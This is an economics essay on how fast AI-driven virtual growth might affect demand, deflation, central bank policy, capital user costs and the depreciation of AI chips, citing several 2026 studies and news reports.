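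Imas was less convinced, arguing that few people want wealth for its own sake. Rich industrialists have usually ended up building libraries or buying things because they wanted other people's admiration. Trammell replied that some people have wanted wealth for its own sake, but that their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Much longer lives, or trusts that never stopped reinvesting, would remove this limit on accumulation. At a halving every 17 years, one careless heir can undo several decades of saving, so the limit is probably stronger than it looks.

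States and firms might pay for growth to keep up with rivals, even if nobody wanted the output. A state might build steel mills because its neighbour was building them. Binder estimates that reinvesting everything instead of half would double a country's relative output in two years, which suggests how quickly a state that held back could fall behind. A firm that expanded too slowly might lose its market. Growth would give both something real, such as security, but only if they stayed ahead of their rivals. States would therefore be no safer if they all doubled their industry at the same time.

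Patel added that selection could have the same effect without a motive. Firms that favour growth become a larger part of the economy by growing, whatever most people prefer. This selection still depends on what the law allows, because a government can tax or break up a firm no matter how fast it grows.

For these reasons, a lack of buyers is a weak argument against continued growth. Imas also concludes that output would probably not shrink. It would shrink only if owners reached a firm limit on what they wanted to consume and also refused to invest. Patel found it hard to imagine people with highly capable AI declining to build more data centres.

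### What would people still buy from each other?

Imas expects human involvement to stay scarce. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that buyers value partly because a person took part. A doctor's job might belong to this sector even if machines did all the paperwork and diagnosis, as long as patients would pay more to hear the result from a human.

In one of Imas's experiments, people bid much more real money for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. Separate groups who were told there would be 500 copies bid much less for the human print, but their bids for the AI print were no different. The bidders seem to have valued a connection with the artist, which is weaker when there are many copies. Imas also uses the example of Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas and rolling back automation after years of cutting staff, because customers valued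 handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats (Fortune, 2026). However, at least the mugs and seats could be provided without human workers.

Trammell doubts that spending will shift mostly to such services. An economist in Mongolia in 1400 might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects machines to keep supplying new kinds of goods in the same way, though he thinks it could go either way. Both economists are partly guessing, and Imas complains that nobody has collected data on what people would pay to keep a human in each job.

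The answer affects ownership as well as jobs. When one person pays another for a haircut, the money stays with people, so the *c* in the ownership rule should count only what people buy from machines. If people in the example spent four-fifths of their budget on one another's services, *c* would be 1 per cent instead of 5, and the ratio of their wealth to the firms' would halve every 69 years instead of every 14. Human services can slow the decline but can't reverse it because, as Patel noted, people will want some of what the machine economy makes, but machines have no reason to prefer services provided by people.

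### Would it count, and would it be worth anything?

Fortune (2026) reports on a popular essay that warned of "Ghost GDP", defined as "output that shows up in national accounts but never circulates through the real economy". The phrase is misleading because most of the output counted in GDP does circulate. People, governments, firms or foreigners buy it, and firms keep the rest as stock. The worry makes more sense if it means that the output circulates only among firms and their owners.

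It is less clear how statisticians should treat machines that belong to nobody. Rabbits count toward GDP as farm output if a farmer raises them, but not if they breed in the wild. A self-copying spacecraft, one of Patel's examples, could resemble either kind of rabbit, or a parent who spends money on children. Imas said the answer depends entirely on the accounting.

Even if all the machines have owners, their growth rate depends on the unit used to measure it. Trammell imagines a year in which one robot can build 100 more while the number of ballet dancers stays the same. The return on investment is then 10,000 per cent measured in robots, but may be close to zero measured in ballet performances, because robots become so cheap relative to dancers.

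Some writers deny that machines alone can create value. In Marx's theory, surplus value is what workers produce beyond their wages. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the strict version, in which total surplus value is proportional to the human labour still in production, so full automation would create none. But this result follows from the definition of surplus value, and it wouldn't stop the amount of steel and the number of robots from doubling.

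*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) is more useful here because it uses GDP to measure production and judges separately whether that production benefits people. On that view, fast growth could be worse than slow growth that gave people larger and more durable improvements in what they can do. A closed loop in which steel and robots were used only to make more steel and robots would have almost no value, or negative value if the mines ruined farmland. It might still have some value if people owned it, since they could later have the factories make things they wanted, much as they can spend savings.

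The machines might also be customers whose welfare matters in its own right. Trammell mentions that a utilitarian could want enormous wealth to create new happy beings, for instance in star-powered simulations. Hanson's emulated people would also have some claim to moral consideration. But as Korinek points out, a machine doesn't need to be conscious to absorb resources, so a machine economy could double many times without containing anyone who benefits.

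## Does faster virtual growth cause deflation?

Deflation is a fall in the general price level, the average of all prices weighted by how much people spend on each good. Faster virtual growth makes virtual services cheaper relative to food and housing. It causes deflation only if total spending, measured in money, grows more slowly than total output. Central banks and governments can usually keep spending growing fast enough to avoid deflation. This would be hardest if AI took over most paid work and the people who lost their wages stopped spending.

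### Cheaper AI and the general price level

Suppose people spend 90 per cent of their money on physical goods and 10 per cent on virtual services, and that these shares stay fixed. In one year physical output grows by 2 per cent and virtual output doubles, so total output grows by about 9 per cent. The table shows how prices change at four rates of growth in total spending.

| Growth in money spending | Physical prices | Virtual prices | General price level |
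|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2% | −50% | −8.3% |
| 5% | +2.9% | −47.5% | −3.8% |
| 9.1% | +7.0% | −45.5% | 0% |
| 11.3% | +9.1% | −44% | +2.0% |

Virtual services become 49 per cent cheaper relative to physical goods in every row. The general price level falls in the first two rows only because spending grows too slowly to buy all the extra output at the old average price.

A central bank that wanted 2 per cent inflation would have to aim for the bottom row. It could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, or buy bonds with newly created money, but it can influence only the average. Physical prices would have to rise by 9 per cent a year to offset the collapse in virtual prices, and a family that spent most of its income on food and rent would not believe that inflation was 2 per cent. The central bank might reasonably let the average fall a little instead.

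AI accounts for less than 1 per cent of spending, so its effect on average prices is still small. Korinek and McKelvey put an upper limit of 4 percentage points on the growth that the statistics missed in 2025. The same limit applies to hidden price falls, because the same money would have bought that much more. Measured consumer prices rose by 2.7 per cent that year, according to Fox Business' *Inflation held steady in December, remaining well above the Fed's 2% target*, so at the limit, prices really fell by a little over 1 per cent. That is very unlikely, since it assumes that every improvement in AI reached the final buyer. Even if it were true, it would not have made loans harder to repay, because better quality doesn't reduce anyone's income in money.

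### Prices in late 2026

American inflation is well above target. Consumer prices rose by 0.4 per cent between September and October 2026. There is no official annual rate because a government shutdown left statisticians without prices for October 2025, according to CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026). Riccardo Trezzi, a former economist at the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank), roughly estimates it at 4 per cent, or 2.8 per cent without food and energy. The Fed's 2 per cent target uses a slightly different index, which rose by 3.8 per cent over the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Data Show Prices Rising Ahead of January 2027 Fed Meeting* (2026).

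Some of the fastest increases are in things that the AI boom uses.

| | Price change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI services of fixed quality | −94% a year | 2023–25 |
| Computers | nearly +10% | Year to September 2026 |
| Electricity | +6.7% | 2025 |
| Petrol | more than +37% | Year to October 2026 |

Computers had been getting cheaper for years, but their prices have started to rise. The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026) attributes the change to more expensive chips, and reports that investment in AI has helped raise the prices of chips, electricity and consumer electronics. AI companies and laptop makers need some of the same scarce parts, particularly memory. Electricity prices rose another 0.9 per cent in October, and in November voters elected dozens of candidates who had promised to slow the construction of data centres.

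AI's direct contribution to inflation is still probably small. Suppose a household spends 1 per cent of its budget on computers, 2.5 per cent on electricity and 3 per cent on petrol. At the rates in the table, computers and electricity together add less than 0.3 percentage points to its cost of living, and AI caused only part of that. Petrol, which the war with Iran has made expensive, adds 1.1 points. AI may have a larger effect by raising total spending, since companies are paying builders and chip makers hundreds of billions of dollars a year before most of the benefits arrive.

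Faster virtual growth may raise prices before it lowers them. A data centre needs chips, power and electricians immediately, but the services it sells may take years to lower other firms' costs. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, expects AI to hold prices down. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls that a long-run bet and says AI is clearly adding to inflation at the moment.

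Fed officials disagree about how much the boom matters. They raised their main interest rate in September and held it at 3.75 to 4 per cent in October, though two of the 12 voters wanted another rise. Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady* reports that some officials worry that AI spending is pushing prices up. Warsh replied that the economy was not overheating and that higher productivity might let it grow faster without inflation. Analysts in The Business Times' *After Fed’s expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* note that he repeatedly said AI investment had already responded to higher rates. The Bank of Canada raised its rate the same day. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, has since said that a half-point rise is possible at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.

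In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh discusses higher energy prices and says the Fed has to stop price rises in a few industries from spreading to everything else. This is almost how the table above describes the Fed's task. If AI services became a large part of spending and their prices kept collapsing, the Fed would have to stop those price falls from spreading.

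None of this rules out deflation later. Warsh has called AI a "shock" that will create wealth, though the path may be "very bumpy" (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026).

### What if wages no longer buy the output?

The case for deflation rests on what happens to spending when AI replaces workers. It goes roughly like this:

1. A firm replaces an employee with an AI agent because the agent is cheaper.
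2. The employee loses a wage and spends less.
3. Other firms sell less, so their profits fall.
4. Those firms cut costs by replacing more employees.
5. Output per worker keeps rising, but fewer people can afford the output, so firms cut prices or leave machines idle.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third requires a further assumption. Suppose an agent that costs $10,000 replaces an accountant who earned $100,000. The accountant's spending falls, but the firm has an extra $90,000. That money goes to customers if competition forces the firm to cut prices, to shareholders if it pays a dividend, or to builders if it builds a new warehouse. Total spending falls only if somebody holds on to the money and no bank or government puts it back to use.

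In February 2026, an essay built on this argument alarmed investors. James Van Geelen, founder of the analysis firm Citrini Research, wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. The essay, which is the source of the phrase "Ghost GDP", is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crash. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

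*‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the scenario. Companies adopt AI to protect their profits, which at first reach record levels. They lay off office workers, who by Citrini's figures hold half of American jobs and account for three-quarters of discretionary spending. Sales fall, and companies respond by adopting more AI. Displaced professionals take gig work and push down wages there too. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the main American share index has fallen by 38 per cent from its peak. People with excellent credit records can no longer pay their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because customers have used AI to write their own programs.

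The essay also discusses middlemen such as travel sites, food delivery apps and card networks, which earn much of their income because people don't have time to compare prices. Agents do have time, so in the essay these margins disappear. But this gives little reason to expect a collapse in demand, because restaurants and their customers gain whatever a delivery app loses in fees.

Citrini writes that the feedback loop has "no natural brake", but Lichtenberg suggests several. Cheaper goods make a lower income go further, and the money people save can pay for things that don't exist yet. When frozen food and other changes cut farming from 30 or 40 per cent of American jobs to between 2 and 5 per cent, other work replaced it. That shift took decades, whereas the change in Citrini's essay takes about two years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*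 that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, accused the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

The scenario can therefore happen only if AI spreads through office work within about two years, few new jobs appear for the people it displaces, owners neither spend nor invest their gains, and the government does very little. So far the economy looks nothing like the scenario. In the autumn of 2026 American unemployment was 4.1 per cent, claims for unemployment insurance were at their lowest in generations, and consumer spending was driving growth of more than 3 per cent a year. This is only mild evidence against the scenario, since its worst events are set in 2027 and 2028.

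### A stress test of the demand argument

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns a similar story into equations and calls the result a stress test. The starting point is that workers spend more of their income than owners do. Chen assumes that people spend 85 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of profit. Wages are now 56 per cent of income, so consumption comes to

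0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44 = 0.54

or 54 per cent of output. If wages fell to 40 per cent of income, consumption would fall to 43 per cent of output, a drop of about a fifth. Chen chose 15 cents to make the test severe and cites studies that put the figure at 30 to 40. At 35 cents, the same fall in wages would reduce consumption by about an eighth.

Lower sales squeeze profit margins, which leads firms to automate more. But AI also creates new tasks for people, such as checking its work. If new tasks appear fast enough, workers' share of income doesn't fall. If they appear too slowly, the share falls and then settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the feedback between lower sales and automation dominates, and the share falls toward zero.

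Chen simulates ten years in which AI's capability grows by 5, 20 or 40 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, with no response from governments, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent. Consumption fell by 5 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, though that took 18 months. GDP might still hold steady or rise, because AI keeps adding to output.

The result depends heavily on who loses income. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for between 47 and 65 per cent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI might take over. If their incomes fell by 10 per cent and they cut their spending by the same percentage, total consumption would fall by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent.

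A crisis in this model requires a combination of strong feedback from weak sales to automation, much faster adoption than for past technologies, and large losses among high earners. Chen ran 2,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14 per cent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis, although Chen compares it with the chance of a major financial crisis in any decade.

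The mathematics is also weaker than the simulations suggest. With Chen's parameters, the published formula puts the threshold for runaway displacement at about 44 per cent a year, yet the paper presents its extreme scenario as runaway at only 40 per cent. The paper also argues that stronger feedback makes workers' share of income less stable, but in the published proof it makes that share more stable. The stress test is best read as a careful list of things that would have to go wrong.

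Chen gives Ghost GDP a precise meaning, as the gap between growth in output and growth in total wages. The link to prices comes from an old identity,

*M* × *V* = *P* × *Y*

where *M* is the amount of money, *P* the price level, *Y* real output and *V* the velocity of money, or how often each dollar pays for something in a year. If income moves from workers to owners who spend less of it, Chen argues, velocity falls. With the same amount of money and more output, prices then have to fall.

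Velocity in the United States did fall, by 36 per cent between 1997 and 2025. Chen considers this consistent with the theory, but the decline in workers' share of income can explain only a small part of it. In Chen's formula, the whole decline since 1960 would lower velocity by less than 15 per cent. The formula also leaves out investment, so it treats profit spent on a data centre as money that stopped circulating. More importantly, prices rose throughout those years, because the money supply grew by more than enough to offset the fall in velocity. If velocity falls by 10 per cent, 11 per cent more money keeps total spending the same.

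Some evidence supports the first step, from jobs to wages. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those most exposed to AI. But wages in the same occupations had already lagged between 2015 and 2019, and the additional slowdown after 2019 could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so AI could have affected wages for little of the period. Employment showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI.

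### Could output actually shrink?

Imas works out the conditions under which an economy would produce less after AI took over most jobs. In his simplest model, firms produce only what people want to buy, so output is

*Y* = *B* ÷ (1 − *m*)

where *B* is basic spending that doesn't depend on income, and *m* is the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend on average. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. When wages are 60 per cent of income, *m* is 0.62. If *B* is 38, output is 100.

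AI then cuts wages to 5 per cent of income and prices by 30 per cent. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only a little, to 40, because people already have most of what they want. With most income going to owners, *m* falls to about 0.24. Output drops to 52, although the machines could produce far more than before.

At these numbers, output would fall once wages dropped below 57 per cent of income, even without full automation. But by Chen's figures, the American wage share has fallen from about 69 per cent in 1960 to 56 per cent, while output has grown several times over. So the simple model is missing something important. One possibility is that cheaper goods raise basic spending by more than Imas assumes. If they raised it by half, wages could fall to 33 per cent of income before output shrank.

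The simple model's larger omission is investment, which it sets to zero. When owners save, banks and financial markets normally lend the money to people who want to build something. Extra saving pushes interest rates down until enough people want to borrow. Imas therefore adds investment, at 15 per cent of output before AI arrives. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment would have to rise above 50 per cent of output. He considers that unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If interest rates hit a floor before investment reaches that level, output falls to about 37.

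But an economy where machines can do nearly all the work would have many more profitable projects. In Binder's calculations, such an economy could put as much as 70 per cent of its output into new machines, power stations and factories before extra saving stopped speeding up growth. The danger is greatest in between, when AI has replaced many office workers but robots can't yet build much, so wages have fallen and there is little new to invest in.

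Imas argues that output would shrink only if owners had all they wanted, wages collapsed, interest rates hit a floor and governments didn't react. He finds each condition plausible alone but doubts that all four would occur together. Rich owners might, for example, come to want life extension or AI companions. He expects weak demand to slow growth but not reverse it. He also warns that GDP is the wrong measure of the harm, since people who lose their only income suffer even if the economy keeps growing.

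Imas describes a slower route to the same result, from *Robots Are Us* by Benzell and colleagues. In that model, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and their savings pay for the economy's machines. Software that lasts longer first raises programmers' pay, then makes new programmers unnecessary. As wages fall, so do savings. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, while the stock of machines shrinks by 65 per cent. The decline comes from too little saving, rather than too much as in the demand argument, and it doesn't happen if people save a larger share of their wages.

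### What could central banks and governments do?

A central bank normally responds to weak spending by cutting interest rates. With its rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, the Fed can cut by nearly four points. It can't go far below zero, because people can hold cash, which pays no interest but keeps its face value. Deflation makes this limit more of a problem. If prices fall by 4 per cent a year, someone who borrows at zero repays money that buys 4 per cent more goods, as great a burden as paying 4 per cent interest when prices are stable.

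AI affects interest rates in two opposite ways, so it is uncertain how soon central banks might reach that floor. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to raise the natural rate, the interest rate at which spending matches what the economy can produce, as companies compete for power, equipment and skilled workers. In Imas's model, the natural rate falls because income moves to owners who save most of it. Both could be right, with rates high during the construction boom and low later if wages collapse.

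Central banks might also misread the economy because, as Korinek and McKelvey point out, they judge it from national accounts that barely show the AI sector. A central bank that had become used to slow growth and low inflation could react late if the hidden growth suddenly appeared in the statistics.

If rate cuts weren't enough, a government could give people money to spend. Usually, paying for this with newly created money would cause inflation, but during deflation the central bank wants some upward pressure on prices. The amounts could be very large. In Imas's simple example, the government would have to move about half of all income from owners to workers to bring output back to 100. That is an upper estimate, because the example leaves out investment.

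Speed could be a bigger difficulty than cost. Chen gives rough delays for each kind of response:

| Response | Delay |
|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance and other automatic payments | Up to 6 months |
| Interest rates and bond purchases | 1 to 6 months |
| New payments or taxes that need legislation | 1 to 3 years |
| Retraining and a shorter working week | 3 to 10 years |

The fast responses keep people spending for a while, but they don't replace wages that are permanently lost. In Chen's simulation with AI improving by 20 per cent a year, a large transfer programme that starts after six months keeps workers' share of income above 40 per cent. A programme less than a third as large that starts after two years does little to stop the fall. The model's weaknesses affect these results, but the advantage of planning payments in advance doesn't depend on the simulation.

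Tax revenue would also shrink just as more people needed help, because governments in rich countries depend on income and payroll taxes. Chen proposes taxing the compute used for inference. Imas prefers a national investment fund that owns shares in companies and pays a dividend to every citizen, as Alaska's does with its oil money. He argues that the fund would support spending without discouraging investment. He also argues that nobody should be able to sell their stake, because people who sold might end up with neither wages nor capital. The fund would help in both of his models because it gives people money to spend and keeps up saving. But a government would have to buy the shares before they became very expensive, or take them through something much like a tax.

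### Who loses if prices fall?

Debtors with fixed payments would suffer first, because their debts don't shrink when prices and wages do. For example, a family might earn $6,000 a month and pay $2,000 of it on a fixed-rate mortgage. The next table shows the family's position after five years in which wages, prices or both fall by 5 per cent a year.

| | Monthly income | Mortgage as share of income | Money left, at original prices |
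|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6,000 | 33% | $4,000 |
| Only prices fall | $6,000 | 33% | $5,170 |
| Prices and wages fall | $4,640 | 43% | $3,410 |
| Only wages fall | $4,640 | 43% | $2,640 |

Deflation makes the family better off in the second row, where AI has made goods cheaper and its wages have held up. In the third row, its wages buy as many goods as before, but the mortgage takes a larger share of those wages. The family is worst off in the last row, which has no deflation, so cheaper goods help even a family whose income is falling. Chen accepts that cheaper goods could offset much of the damage but expects them to help less if firms keep their savings as profit, or if housing, health care and education don't get cheaper.

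Defaults can rise much faster than incomes fall. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times the payments due has about a 2 per cent chance of default each year. The chance rises to 18 per cent if the income falls by 20 per cent, and to 40 per cent if it falls by 30 per cent. This would threaten the banking system only if the income losses were permanent, hit many borrowers at once and left them unable to renegotiate their loans.

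People who live on savings or a fixed pension gain from deflation because their money buys more. Lenders gain too, but only while borrowers can repay. Workers without debts could still lose their jobs, because employers find it hard to cut wages and may dismiss people instead. Governments would owe the same amount while collecting less tax.

AI companies and their suppliers are also borrowing heavily to build data centres. Their debts are fixed, while the price of the service they sell falls by more than 90% a year. As long as they sell enough more of it each year, their revenue grows and the debt is manageable. If sales volume stopped rising fast enough to offset the falling price, they would face the family's problem even without general deflation, and their lenders would be left with chips that had lost much of their value to newer ones.

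## What does faster virtual growth make obsolete?

Faster virtual growth speeds up obsolescence for whatever virtual services can replace, such as older AI models, some software and some human skills. Obsolescence is the loss of an asset's or skill's value because something better or cheaper appears. A chip can lose most of its resale value this way while still working as well as when it was new. Faster virtual growth can also raise the value of things that the virtual economy needs and can't quickly get more of, which in 2026 included old chips.

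### What a machine has to earn

Economists measure the pressure on an owner with the user cost of capital, which is what an asset must earn in a year for its owner to break even:

user cost = price × (interest rate + wear + expected price fall)

Suppose a machine costs $100, interest is 5 per cent and wear reduces the machine's capacity by 10 per cent each year. It must earn $15 a year to cover $5 of interest and $10 of wear. If new machines of the same kind also get 40 per cent cheaper each year, it must earn $55, because next year buyers will be able to get a new one for $60.

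*Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the simple sum becomes inaccurate when the rates are this large. After a year the machine has 90 per cent of its capacity left and sells for 90 per cent of $60, or $54. An owner who borrowed $100 owes $105, so the machine must have earned $51 to cover the difference. The simple sum gives $55 because it also counts a $4 price fall on the tenth of the machine that had already worn away.

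The required earnings are high relative to the machine's price, but they fall as the price falls. A machine bought next year for $60 has to earn only about $31. Bontadini and colleagues apply the formula to AI capital and treat a falling yearly cost as an early sign that AI will spread to other industries.

Geske and colleagues used more than 3,000 resale prices of Compaq and Gateway computers between 1990 and 2001 to estimate why computers lose value. On average the computers sold for about 9 per cent of their original price. Cheaper replacements explained over half of the loss. About a quarter came from falling behind current technology, for instance because an old computer couldn't run new software. Adding a second old computer wouldn't help, since a program that needs a 400-megahertz processor won't run well on two 200-megahertz ones. Most of the rest was an immediate discount for being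 second-hand, and ageing itself caused almost no loss.

### Why firms scrap machines that still work

Firms discard computers that still work once they earn less than the technicians, software and other support they need cost, according to Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*. Without support costs, a firm could in theory keep using a machine that never wore out forever, even as it earned a little less each year.

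Whelan's example is a $1,000 computer that costs $150 a year to support. The next table shows how long a firm would keep it if the computer's earnings fell at various rates, ignoring interest and wear.

| Yearly fall in earnings | First-year earnings needed to recover the price | Years in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $384 | 9 |
| 20% | $515 | 6 |
| 40% | $735 | 4 |
| 60% | $929 | 2 |

Faster progress therefore shortens a computer's useful life even though the computer itself hasn't changed. It also makes the resale price fall faster as the scrapping date approaches, because a buyer gets fewer profitable years.

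A low resale price is weak evidence that an old computer produces little. In the 1990s, official American estimates put the annual loss of value for most kinds of computing equipment at 27 to 35 per cent, even after adjusting for the higher quality of new models. Physical decay can hardly explain this, because the data came from IBM equipment under contracts that required IBM to repair any wear. Whelan found that assuming no wear and annual support costs of 17 per cent of the purchase price best fitted the figures for mainframes. On those assumptions, the stock of mainframe capital in productive use in 1997 was 72 per cent larger than the official accounts showed.

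### Build now or wait?

The user-cost formula comes from comparing a purchase today with the same purchase later, so a firm can also use it to decide when to build. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million battery plant that would earn $25 million a year after running costs, with interest at 5 per cent and wear at 10 per cent. Its engineers expect better designs from AI agents to make an equivalent plant 40 per cent cheaper every year.

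By the same calculation as for the $100 machine, owning the plant for its first year would cost $51 million and bring in only $25 million, so the company waits. A year later the plant's price is $60 million and owning it for a year costs about $31 million, still more than the $25 million it would bring in. After two years the price is $36 million and the yearly cost is about $18 million, so the company builds.

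| Expected yearly fall in the price of a plant | Cost of owning it for the first year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15m | Build now |
| 10% | $24m | Build now |
| 20% | $33m | Wait two years |
| 40% | $51m | Wait two years |
| 80% | $87m | Wait one year |

Rapid virtual research can therefore delay physical investment, but the delay doesn't keep growing as research speeds up, because faster research 
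increases the saving from waiting and also makes the cheap plant available sooner. The table assumes that the plant's income stays at $25 million. If rivals with cheaper plants pushed down the price of batteries, the company might wait longer.

Some investments are worth making at once, however fast designs improve. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $260,000 of work a year. Even if robots got 40 per cent cheaper every year, owning one for the first year would cost only about $15,000. Data centres may be in a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a paper on AI investment and production, finds that a new centre typically brings in more than its initial cost within a few quarters. Figures from Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, imply a slower payback. In Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, an Italian news report, he says a gigawatt of AI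 capacity costs about $50 billion and earns about $40 billion a year. At the battery plant's rates, with equipment 40 per cent cheaper next year, building now would still pay if annual running costs were below about $14 billion. But Huang sells the equipment, and revenue this high depends on computing power staying scarce.

Waiting for an improvement also makes no sense if the owner can add it later. A cement plant can install better control software in an existing kiln, but a better kiln shape requires a new kiln. Similarly, companies can secure the land and grid connection for a project first and choose the machines last. This is more useful when construction takes a long time, because a design can be out of date before the plant opens.

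Progress also sometimes depends on building. If robot makers learn mainly by making robots, and all their customers wait for a cheaper model, that model will take a long time to arrive.

Finally, equipment can get more expensive. A $100 machine whose price is expected to rise by 10 per cent has to earn only about $5 in the coming year, because the rising price makes up for the wear. This makes buyers hurry. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this happening in early 2026. Companies that rent out AI chips rushed to secure hardware before prices rose further, which tightened supply and pushed prices up again.

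### High returns and long-lived assets

Virtual growth could lower the value of assets that it doesn't replace. If investors could earn 50 per cent a year from data centres, they would sell a toll bridge that returned 5 per cent, and its price would fall until the tolls gave a buyer 50 per cent as well.

A payment of $1 a year for ever is worth $1 divided by the interest rate, so its value falls from $20 at 5 per cent to $2 at 50 per cent. Assets with shorter lives lose less value as the rate rises.

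| $1 a year for | Value at 5% | Value at 50% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.72 | $1.41 | 48% |
| 10 years | $7.72 | $1.97 | 75% |
| 30 years | $15.37 | $2.00 | 87% |
| Ever | $20.00 | $2.00 | 90% |

At a discount rate of 50 per cent, payments more than ten years away are worth almost nothing today. Owners of bridges, rented houses and long-dated government bonds would lose most of their wealth on paper, although the bridges would carry as much traffic as before.

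New construction would suffer in the same way. By the simple formula, a $100 building that wears by 2 per cent a year has to earn $7 a year at 5 per cent interest and $52 at 50 per cent. The $100 machine with the falling price would have to earn $100 instead of $55, which is less than double. High interest rates therefore move investment away from houses and bridges and towards equipment that loses its value quickly.

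This movement limits itself to some extent. If builders stop building houses, rents rise until building pays again. Returns on data centres also fall as companies build more of them. Returns of 50 per cent could therefore last only if virtual technology kept improving faster than physical technology, or if machines throughout the economy could multiply at roughly that rate, as in Binder's calculations. Interest rates in 2026 are far below that level.

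### Which physical assets gain?

The bridge lost value because its income stayed the same. If the income from an asset grows at a steady rate *g* and the interest rate is *r*, an asset that pays $1 next year is worth

$1 ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Suppose the interest rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent. A site that rents for $1 a year forever falls in value from $20 to $2. If the rent instead grows by 30 per cent a year from now on, the site is worth $5. At 45 per cent growth it is worth $20 again, and above that the owner gains. A single large jump in rent can also restore the site's value. If a data centre company pays ten times what a farmer paid, the site is worth $20 even if the rent never rises again.

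Not all land gains value. A field beside a large substation might become extremely valuable while a remote field loses value because interest rates have risen. An office building could lose value both because of higher interest rates and because AI agents don't need office space. A windy hillside gains value if its owner can sell electricity at whatever price data centres will pay. If the owner has already sold 20 years of output at a fixed price, most of the gain goes to the customer.

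How long a gain lasts depends on whether anyone can make more of the asset. SemiAnalysis reports that the rush for AI computing raised the price of memory chips, optical fibre, data-centre space and gas turbines. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Factories can eventually make more memory and turbines, so their owners' gains should shrink as production grows. Gains from owning windy hillsides should last longer because nobody can make more of them, although better transmission lines can bring distant ones into competition.

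### How long does an AI chip keep its value?

AI chips are the asset that most resembles the $100 machine, and investors disagree about how fast their value falls. Companies spread a chip's cost over its expected life, so assuming a longer life lowers the cost they report each year. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported costs over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate these costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. When Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, its reported costs for 2025 fell by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What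 He Said Next*).

At the end of 2025, the evidence suggested that AI chips would have short useful lives. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, Mihir Kshirsagar reported that the rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10. He argued that limited power would push data centres to retire old chips. Suppose a data centre has one megawatt and its old chips earn $5 million a year. If new chips would earn $20 million from the same megawatt, keeping the old ones forgoes $15 million a year, minus the cost of owning the new ones. If that cost is below $15 million a year, the data centre gains by replacing the old chips, even if they work perfectly and cover their electricity bill.

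Then the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's index. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives later figures from the investment firm a16z. Between January and October 2026, rents rose by 35 per cent for the H100, 160 per cent for the newer H200 and 120 per cent for the still newer B200. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent.

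Kshirsagar's argument depends on owners being able to get enough new chips to replace the old ones, and in 2026 they couldn't. Better software also let old chips earn more. If the price of an AI task falls by 90 per cent but software lets a chip do 12 times as many tasks, the chip earns 20 per cent more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference probably came from software, though newer chips may also suit agents better. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, says in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for models anyone can download keeps older chips useful.

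Rents have risen, but that is weak evidence about a chip's whole life. An H100 still rents for far less than at its peak, and a shortage can end. Many people who say chips now last longer profit from that belief. Huang, for example, says the cycle people thought was four years is probably eight or more.

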